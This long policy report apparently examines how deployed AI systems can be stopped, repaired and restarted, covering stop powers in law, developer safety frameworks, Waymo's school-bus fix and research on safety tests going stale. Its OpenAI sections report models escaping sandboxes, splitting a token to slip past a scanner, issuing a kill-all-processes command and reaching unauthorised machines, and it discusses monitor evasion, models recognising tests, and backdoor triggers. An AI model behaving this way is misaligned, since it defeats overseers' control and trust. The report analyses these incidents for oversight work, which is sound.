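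I trust the 80% figure for missing stops much more than the 80% figure for missing legal authority. If the disputed cases had gone the other way, the share without a stop would have been about 86%, so the conclusion would hold. The legal figure depends heavily on one instruction. Perez told the models to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to take them down. This rule appears in Claude's reasons for 331 of the 506 legal cases. If all 331 had counted as technical gaps, the legal share would have fallen from 80% to about 28%. Perez's own check reverses only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement between the models, which leaves the legal share at 68% or more.

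### Laws that require a stop

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. That sounds worse than it is, because thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and others are voluntary documents that could not have bound anybody. But the seven are still a thin collection. Apart from the EU's AI Act, they are:

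| Law | What sets off a stop | What must or may happen |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown, unless there is good cause to refuse |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | A finding that a company broke its safety duties | The science minister can order it to end the violation |
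| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident | The company must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require suspension or recall |
| China's rules on generative AI services (2023) | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct violations | The provider must stop generating the content, and regulators can suspend the service |
| China's rules on human-like AI services (2026) | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct violations | The provider must limit or stop the service after finding such a threat, and regulators can order a stop after a refusal |
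| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee disables the system's ability to label its output as AI-made | The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours |

South Korea's emergency power looks the strongest because it does not require a breach of the law. But it could be hard to use, since any central agency may invoke it and none is responsible for preparing to do so. California's rule concerns labelling, and it leaves the system running for every other licensee.

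### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most duties to stop a system on companies. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, and the bank's staff notice that the system rejects creditworthy applicants from one region. Under the Act, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the system is probably "high-risk", a category with stricter duties.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26(5), the bank must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the software company and the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products already on sale. The suspension protects the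 bank's applicants, but other banks can keep using the system.

The software company has to act for those other customers. If it has reason to think that the system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to take corrective action, which can include disabling or recalling the system. It must also tell its distributors and deployers. If it does too little and the authority finds a breach, the authority can use Article 79 to require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to comply, the authority must restrict or recall the system itself. Article 82 gives the authority a similar power over a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

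Perez objects that no public authority can press the stop button that Article 14 requires, and that the Act mostly specifies who informs whom. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. This is a fair criticism of the emergency arrangements, but the authority does have some power, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use. The larger problem is speed. The authority may set a shorter deadline, but the maximum is 15 working days, or three weeks, which is slightly longer than the whole suspension of Fable 5.

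The bank also has to judge the risk using instructions that the provider wrote, and it can't inspect the model. Responsibility can also move away from the company with the most control. If a firm substantially modifies a high-risk system in a way the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment, that firm becomes the new provider. The company that trained the model and still runs it must then give the new provider information and technical access for showing compliance, but these duties don't require it to help stop the system.

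The duties in this example do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The authorities' powers under Article 82 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Perez, but they have much less to enforce against high-risk systems until those duties begin.

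The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93(1)(c) is the only binding provision among the forty documents that applies to the underlying model, and it would be the natural basis for a European version of the Fable 5 order. Like the rest of the Act, it contains no procedure for stopping the agents and other services that companies have built on the model.

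### US law

No AI-specific US law lets a public authority halt a running model. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, shortly before the Fable 5 directive, sets up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine powerful models before release. It states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest, but this held back a new model rather than stopping one already in use.

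State laws on frontier models mostly require reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make developers report critical safety incidents, including some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the official who receives the report any power to stop the model.

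Regulators with broader powers sometimes fill the gap. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. It later obtained a court order banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. These orders can be severe, but they come after an investigation. Orders to delete a model also rely on the company's sworn statement that it has done so, which outsiders can't easily check because anyone with access could have copied the weights.

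A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create a dedicated power to order deployed systems to stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. The bill would apply to companies that offer a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

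The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
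- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify its compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

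The bill sets out a much clearer process than Anthropic got, but it probably would not have covered the Fable 5 case. Amazon found the bypass in testing, the model wrote code because people asked it to, and there were no deaths or reported damage. The Hugging Face attack is a closer fit because the agents broke out of their limits, but OpenAI could argue that it happened during a structured test. Congress could remove that doubt by stating that an incident counts once its effects leave the test environment.

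The Secretary could not use the emergency power on a credible warning alone, because it begins only after an incident. The bill would have the department consider milder measures for that situation, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. It does not specify when an order ends. Perez proposes that emergency orders include their reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency shows a fresh need, and set conditions for resuming service. These additions seem sensible, especially the expiry date, because an agency that has stopped a model risks more blame for restarting it too early than too late.

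Perez reports that the bill had not become law by 4 October 2026. Congress had not agreed on a national AI framework when Lieu introduced it, according to Roll Call (2026). The main federal step since then is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary. It recommends internal controls and outside auditors but contains nothing about halting a system.

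### What developers have promised

Since the law leaves most of the decision to developers, their own safety policies matter a great deal. Perez claims that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. The claim rests on a reading of three documents:

| Framework | What the company may stop or delay | Provision for a running model, according to Perez |
|---|---|---|
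| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Development and deployment, in two of three scenarios about competitors | None |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Deployment, if the remaining risk is unacceptable | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Further development at the "Critical" level of danger, until the company has specified adequate safeguards | None |

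These commitments all apply before release or during development, and a pause can cover only part of the work on a model. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but it continued developing the model.

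Microsoft's older Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, is more practical about systems already in use. It calls for teams to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off a feature, and how long either would take to reach every user. An operator needs this information in an emergency. But a written plan does not oblige anyone to use it, and Perez points out that the standard is written as if the off-switch exists but does not require anyone to build it.

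Developers do sometimes stop running models despite the gap in the frameworks. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in 2025, and xAI suspended Grok's replies on X. But the gap leaves the decision to the company, so outsiders can't point to a threshold and ask why the company ignored it.

Some promises outside the frameworks come closer to a commitment to stop a deployed system. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic said that it would begin deploying preliminary safeguards immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The promise applies to running models, but Anthropic did not commit to suspending a model if the safeguards failed.

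The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by committing companies that sign it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they can't determine that its severe risks are acceptable. But each company decides this itself, and may increasingly rely on AI to do so. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems could end up doing much of the research behind its risk assessments while being capable of hiding evidence. The policy responds by demanding very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence. Giving outside evaluators direct access to the model and its logs would help more, because they could check the evidence themselves.

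## What must be shown before a frozen system resumes?

Before a frozen system resumes, its operator should be able to show what caused the fault, that the repair works on more than the original failures, and that a recurrence would not go unnoticed. Safety-critical industries have long set out such evidence in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a restart, the work behind that argument has six steps:

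1. Preserve the evidence. Engineers copy the weights, memory, prompt, settings and logs before they repair anything, because a rollback or retraining can overwrite them.
2. Find the cause. They reproduce the fault in the copy and change one component at a time until it disappears.
3. Repair the system, and add a second safeguard in case the diagnosis is wrong.
4. Test the repair on the original failures, on new cases with the same cause, and on ordinary work that the repair may have damaged.
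5. Reopen in stages, starting with a few users or low-risk tasks.
6. Watch for recurrence, with a lower threshold for suspending the system again.

An operator can sometimes restart a system before finding the cause of a failure. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o before it had fully explained why the newer one was sycophantic, which was reasonable because the previous version already had a track record. Restoring an old version depends on whether it still works with the systems around it, which was not the case at Knight Capital.

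Reproducing a fault usually takes many attempts, because a model can act differently each time it gets the same prompt. Suppose a fault appears in 20% of replays. One clean replay after the repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked, since the unrepaired system would also pass 80% of the time. It takes 14 clean replays in a row to bring the chance that an unrepaired system would pass them all below 5%.

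The operator should use the same arithmetic to set the length of each stage of reopening. If the fault occurred once in 1,000 sessions, the operator needs about 3,000 sessions without the fault before it can say with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. A canary release that handles 1,000 sessions a day would take about three days to reach that number. A stage that ends after a fixed time may include too few sessions to show that the rate has fallen.

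### Repairing a system that has learned

A fault that a system has learned from its users is harder to repair than an ordinary bug because there is no faulty line of code to delete. Suppose CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, has started recommending an insecure way to store passwords. Its developer has saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, on each of the last 180 days. Engineers can test the middle checkpoint to see which half of the period the fault began in, then repeat the process on that half. Eight tests are enough to find the day it appeared.

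That day may not be the right one to go back to. If bad corrections began arriving on day 100 but the insecure advice only became noticeable on day 120, the checkpoint from day 119 was trained on nearly three weeks of them. The developer should go back to day 99 and retrain on the good data collected since. The search also assumes the fault stayed once it appeared. Gradual drift has no first day, so the developer has to decide how much decline to accept and look for the day the model exceeded that limit.

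To find which data caused the fault, engineers can remove a suspicious batch and train again from the earlier checkpoint. If the fault disappears, and returns when they put the batch back, they have probably found the cause. Each run is expensive for a large model, so they would first narrow the search by date, topic or user account. They can't do any of this if the developer has already deleted the conversations used for training, perhaps to protect its users' privacy.

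Stored memory is easier to clear, but an agent may have summarised a harmful note in another note, saved it to a file or passed it to a second agent. Deleting the original leaves these copies in place, so it is safer to restore the whole memory to its state before the fault and readmit later entries after checking them. If the developer has also trained the model on those memories, clearing them won't undo the changes to its weights.

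Developers can use machine unlearning to try to remove one behaviour from the weights without going back to an old checkpoint, but these methods often only hide the behaviour. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo state-of-the-art unlearning. The researchers were deliberately trying to bring the knowledge back, but an adaptive system keeps training, so its ordinary updates might partly undo unlearning by accident.

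Even compressing the model can reverse the repair. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) examined unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general usefulness. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after the researchers stored the weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. A team that tests the full-precision model and then serves a compressed one could therefore reintroduce the fault after a successful test.

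Keeping the harmful material out of training seems to work much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, and the resulting language models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to teach them that material. This favours going back to a clean checkpoint and retraining without the bad data. But all three studies mainly concern knowledge, and a habit such as flattery may be easier or harder to remove.

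### Why the original test is not enough

The test that exposed a fault is a poor test of the repair, because engineers used it to make the repair. Suppose 200 prompts got CodeBot to recommend the insecure method, and the developer trains it on those prompts until it answers all of them correctly. CodeBot would then pass the test whether it had learned to store passwords safely or only to recognise those 200 prompts.

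The developer can check whether a repair works beyond the cases used to make it by setting some failures aside before the repair starts. It should split the failures by situation, because a reworded copy of a prompt in the repair set is barely a new test. Somebody outside the repair team should hold the reserved cases, which stop being independent evidence if the team keeps adjusting its repair until they pass.

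New test cases should also vary what engineers consider irrelevant to the fault. If they think it affects only passwords, they should also try encryption keys and payment details. They need to check whether the fix has damaged other behavior too, since a model that refuses every question about passwords would pass a safety test but be useless to a programmer.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In 2026 OpenAI suspended internal use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes two of the incidents behind the decision. OpenAI does not describe the model as learning from its users. Unlike earlier models, which usually gave up when they met a restriction, this one often kept looking for a way around it.

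In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its method to the contest. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several who later set records credited it.

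In the other, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It wrote in its comments to the user that this was to get around the scanner.

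OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model further, partly to help it remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable even when the sequence isn't. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This is a weak point because the user wants the task finished and may dismiss a correct alarm.

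OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that everything they missed was low severity. It then restored limited internal access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

This result is only partly reassuring because OpenAI gives no numbers. The catch rate could have gone from 20% to 60% or to 99%. The replay also used situations OpenAI already knew about, a weakness of any test built from past failures. OpenAI says that improving on its incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That would be good evidence that the repair generalised, but OpenAI gives no figures for it either.

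The "low-severity" label also understates how serious some of the missed cases were. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and did no damage only because the command timed out. In another, it connected to other machines belonging to its user without good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach machines belonging to other employees. A reviewer who judged what the model attempted might have rated these actions as more serious.

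Limited access was still defensible because OpenAI kept the model inside the company, monitored it and could stop it again. The published evidence would not have justified a public release.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo repaired its driverless taxis while they kept running. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but after the update, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in its way, and the car would move off.

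Waymo identified the behaviour in October, after the rate of such incidents rose, and installed a fix on the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It later filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already updated. It reported no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses and kept its own count of Waymo's violations. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) listed 19 since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused.

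The cars involved in those five violations may still have had the old software, so the violations don't prove that the fix failed. The 19 violations ran only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish the update until the 17th. Waymo still reassured the district too early, and a temporary stop during school runs would have been useful while the update was going out.

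The later violations are harder to explain away:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes the update |
| 1 December | Another violation in Austin |
| Early December | Waymo and the district run a four-hour test |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Three more violations |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more |
| 25 March | Another |
| 6 November | The federal road safety regulator opens an inquiry into the fix |

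For the joint test, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo described the exercise as collecting data on light patterns and conditions, so it was probably not meant as a pass-or-fail test. A car park also lacks the traffic that causes driving errors on a real street.

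Austin's figures can't settle whether the fix helped, especially without the number of buses the cars met. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the fix was complete, and five in the eight weeks from 18 November to 12 January. About three of those weeks were probably school holidays, so the rate fell to roughly one per school week. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of recording five or fewer violations in that period.

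Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had diagnosed, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by the same date. At least seven of those violations either had another cause or came from the same fault without Waymo making the connection. The repair may have fully fixed the diagnosed fault and left others in place.

One of the January cases clearly had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus, as did five other vehicles. Testing the driving software alone could not have caught this, because the remote worker, who was part of the service, made the mistake.

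The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is now asking whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This could be true even if the weekly rate of incidents dropped sharply, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was finished, and NHTSA went on investigating for almost a year afterward. Outsiders can't check whether the rate dropped because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

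Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If so, the problem may now be under control, because that period includes nearly three months of the new school year. But getting it under control took at least four months longer than Waymo suggested when it announced that the fix was complete.

The district's condition for resuming was also bad. It wanted Waymo to guarantee that its cars would obey the law, which no driver can guarantee. The district could have set a maximum rate of violations instead, measured over a stated number of encounters with school buses. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of buses a week, so it could have collected that evidence fairly quickly, with safety drivers on board if necessary.

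### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI set itself an even vaguer condition in September 2026. It had paused training of its most capable models, and most of their internal use, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards in place. That left the judgment to OpenAI, and the condition included no test or threshold that outsiders could check.

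OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the work done during the pause. Teams of AI agents, told to try to break out of its research environments, found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred the models in training from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

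This was a better test than the replay of the long-horizon model because the agents searched for new ways out instead of repeating the one OpenAI already knew about. Blocking internet access also helps against escape routes that nobody has found, as long as the block holds.

OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, and the long-horizon model had previously spent an hour on one.

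One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so everyone who relied on the released version still had the flaw. As with Waymo's letter of 5 November, a fix existed but was not yet running everywhere, so a restart test has to check the version in use.

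### Who should check the repair?

Usually only the developer can diagnose a fault quickly, because it has the logs, the weights and the people who built the system. Outside investigations can be slow. CBS News reported that the NTSB's inquiry into Waymo could take 12 to 14 months. If every suspension had to last that long, companies would be even more reluctant to order one.

But a developer loses money while its system is down, and it tends to test the explanation it already believes. Outsiders found problems that Waymo and OpenAI had missed or left out. Austin's cameras recorded violations after Waymo had declared its update complete. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Such a weakness is serious when the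 case for restarting relies on what those monitors saw.

METR and Redwood published the findings of that review on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. The review was therefore not an independent approval of the October restart. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, government testers had at least tried the new safeguards, although they published no results.

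A sensible arrangement would have the developer diagnose and repair the fault and an outside reviewer run the final test. The reviewer would receive the preserved copy of the faulty system and the repaired version, choose test cases the developer had not seen, and confirm that the repaired version was the one in service. The review could be done in days if the two sides had agreed on access beforehand. A small internal tool hardly needs outside review, but a system that can cause severe or irreversible harm does, at least before it reopens to everyone.

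NHTSA's questions to Waymo would be a good starting list for such a reviewer. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA (2025) asked which software version each car was running during an incident, whether Waymo had grounded any vehicles, and what it did before returning them to the road. It also asked for every relevant software change, whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version, and the criteria and results of every test. Waymo had finished its update more than two weeks before the letter. Because it had never taken the cars off the road, it had no restart to justify, and nobody outside the company had to approve the repair before passengers and schoolchildren depended on it.

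## When does an earlier safety test stop applying?

A reviewer who approves a repaired system has tested one version of it under one set of conditions. Applying the result to the system people use means assuming that it matches the tested system in every respect that affects the result. When that assumption fails, the test no longer applies, even if the reviewer made no mistakes.

The assumption that an earlier safety test still applies is easiest to defend for a locked model because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, users get the same model that a government institute tested.

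The tested and running versions don't have to be identical. A new colour scheme won't affect whether CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, refuses to write malware. But each of the five places where a change can sit gives the assumption a way to fail:

| Source of the change | How an earlier result can stop applying |
|---|---|
| Weights updated from live use | CodeBot refused to write malware in the test, but users' corrections have since altered the weights behind its refusals |
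| Frequent retraining and replacement | The report describes the March version, and users now get the June version under the same name |
| Stored memory or skills | Evaluators tested an agent with an empty memory, and it now has six months of notes |
| Instructions, tools, filters or routing | Evaluators tested a model without internet access, and someone has since given it a browser |
| New conditions around a fixed model | A translation model did well on text from one region, and people now use it in another, with different idioms |

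Sometimes the original test never covered the problem. An expert interviewed by Brecker and colleagues described a health system that counted users' steps to detect certain illnesses. It worked well in testing, but in use it failed on a person with a rare illness that affected their walking differently. The developers first suspected a hardware fault. Repeating the original test would not have helped, because it included nobody with that illness.

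### Three hypothetical scenarios

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three hypothetical ways in which CodeBot's test results could go out of date over six months.

In one case, CodeBot could do little to exploit software vulnerabilities when evaluators tested it, but it then becomes more capable by learning from security researchers who discuss such vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. In another, described earlier, its refusals gradually weaken as users push back.

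In the remaining scenario, CodeBot learns to recognise tests. Formal questions and systematic probing tend to come from evaluators, and CodeBot becomes more cautious in response to them than it is with ordinary users. This scenario would be the hardest to deal with, because a retest would give the same reassuring result as before.

Experiments give the most support to the scenario of weakening refusals. They also show that it can happen without any pushback from users.

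### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied what happens when a customer fine-tunes a finished model on a small set of examples. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, both before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

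After one pass of training on Alpaca, a common dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, another harmless dataset, had a similar but smaller effect. Training with larger steps or smaller batches generally increased harmfulness more, but extra passes through the data did not always increase it further. With 500 examples of a model refusing harmful requests mixed in, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 19.7%, still more than three times the original.

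Researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless three nonsense words followed them. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the standard test and 63.3% with the words added. A model can therefore score well on a standard test and still behave very badly on other prompts. The result doesn't show that a model would learn to recognise tests by itself, because the researchers trained this behaviour in deliberately.

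These models are now old, and the customers in this setting choose the training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined models that generate their own training data. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. All the models the team tested became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training themselves and tested two models every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

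Several of these were base models, which have had little or no training to refuse harmful requests, so the result may not carry over to a finished product. But a computer-use agent in the same study refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites at first, and did neither after training itself.

### Memory can do it without any change to the weights

No major developer appears to serve a general-purpose model that continuously learns from its users, so experiments on memory are more relevant to current products. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of practice on ordinary programming problems. The agent summarised what had worked, and the researchers put those summaries in its context. Its weights stayed the same, but its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6%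 to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, store experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. The models carried out more harmful tasks in all 21 comparisons, with increases of between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. The researchers also tested whether a longer prompt alone might distract a model from its safety training. In a separate run on web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks without memories and 51% with them. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories, it carried out 38%, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than the length of the prompt.

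The researchers attribute this to stored experience consisting mostly of ways to get things done. An agent that retrieves three examples of finished tasks is more likely to finish the next one. Adding examples of refusals to the memory reduced the harm but also made the agent fail harmless tasks more often, so a retest needs to cover ordinary work as well as dangerous requests.

Some of the increase came from greater competence rather than greater willingness. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that went from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. The agent had previously failed the harmful task because of formatting errors. The old result was still misleading in those cases, but more refusal training might not fix the problem.

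The decline can also be sudden. In a simulated customer service job run by Shao and colleagues, an agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was one scenario with ten test questions, so it doesn't show how common such collapses are. But a collapse this sudden could go undetected for weeks between monthly tests.

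Changes to the program around a model can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used software to optimise a coding agent's workflow for performance. The resulting workflow made three attempts and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step tended to select more detailed answers, including more detailed malware. The same study found that agents built or used insecure tools in 65.5% of cases on average. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so this is evidence of a hazard but doesn't show that safety declined.

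All these results come from benchmarks, mostly scored by other AI models, and Zhao and colleagues followed their agents for only about 800 steps. The percentages are therefore not predictions for a commercial assistant, but they are good evidence against assuming that a test of a model with an empty memory still applies once its memory is full.

There is less evidence about what happens after a repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found few that retested agents after they resumed learning. Most measured whether an attack worked or a defence blocked it at the time. The review also explains why inspecting each memory for harmful content isn't enough. A note that a manager once waived an identity check for a known customer is harmless as a record, but it becomes dangerous if the agent treats it as a general rule.

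### What a changed score proves

A different score on a retest means the system's answers have changed, but the reason may be unclear, as in a 2023 dispute about ChatGPT.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On one task, saying whether a number was prime, GPT-4 did far worse in June. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether either model was improving or declining in general, though many people took the result as proof that ChatGPT was getting dumber.

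The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reported a test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Apparently both versions were guessing, and the guess had changed. The article distinguishes between capability, which a model mostly gets from its long initial training, and behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change cheaply and often. It found no evidence of lost capability.

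Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But their composites were much easier than the reply's, so both sets of results could be correct. They were random, and about 95% of composites in that range have a factor below 30, which the reply had deliberately excluded. A model that detected small factors and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 97% on the revised test but only 50% on a mix of primes and the reply's composites.

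The revised study also found that the June version had stopped working through the problem when asked to. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. This was a real loss for anyone who relied on that prompt, even if a different prompt might have worked. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered also fell, from 52% to 10%, mainly because it had started adding formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the share that worked rose from 52% to 70%.

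A test of refusals measures behaviour, so a change in behaviour matters even if the model's abilities are the same. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a lower score may only mean that the new version needs a different prompt, so it doesn't show that the danger has gone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) call this sensitivity to prompts one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, along with whether a test measures what it is supposed to and whether the model has already seen the answers in training.

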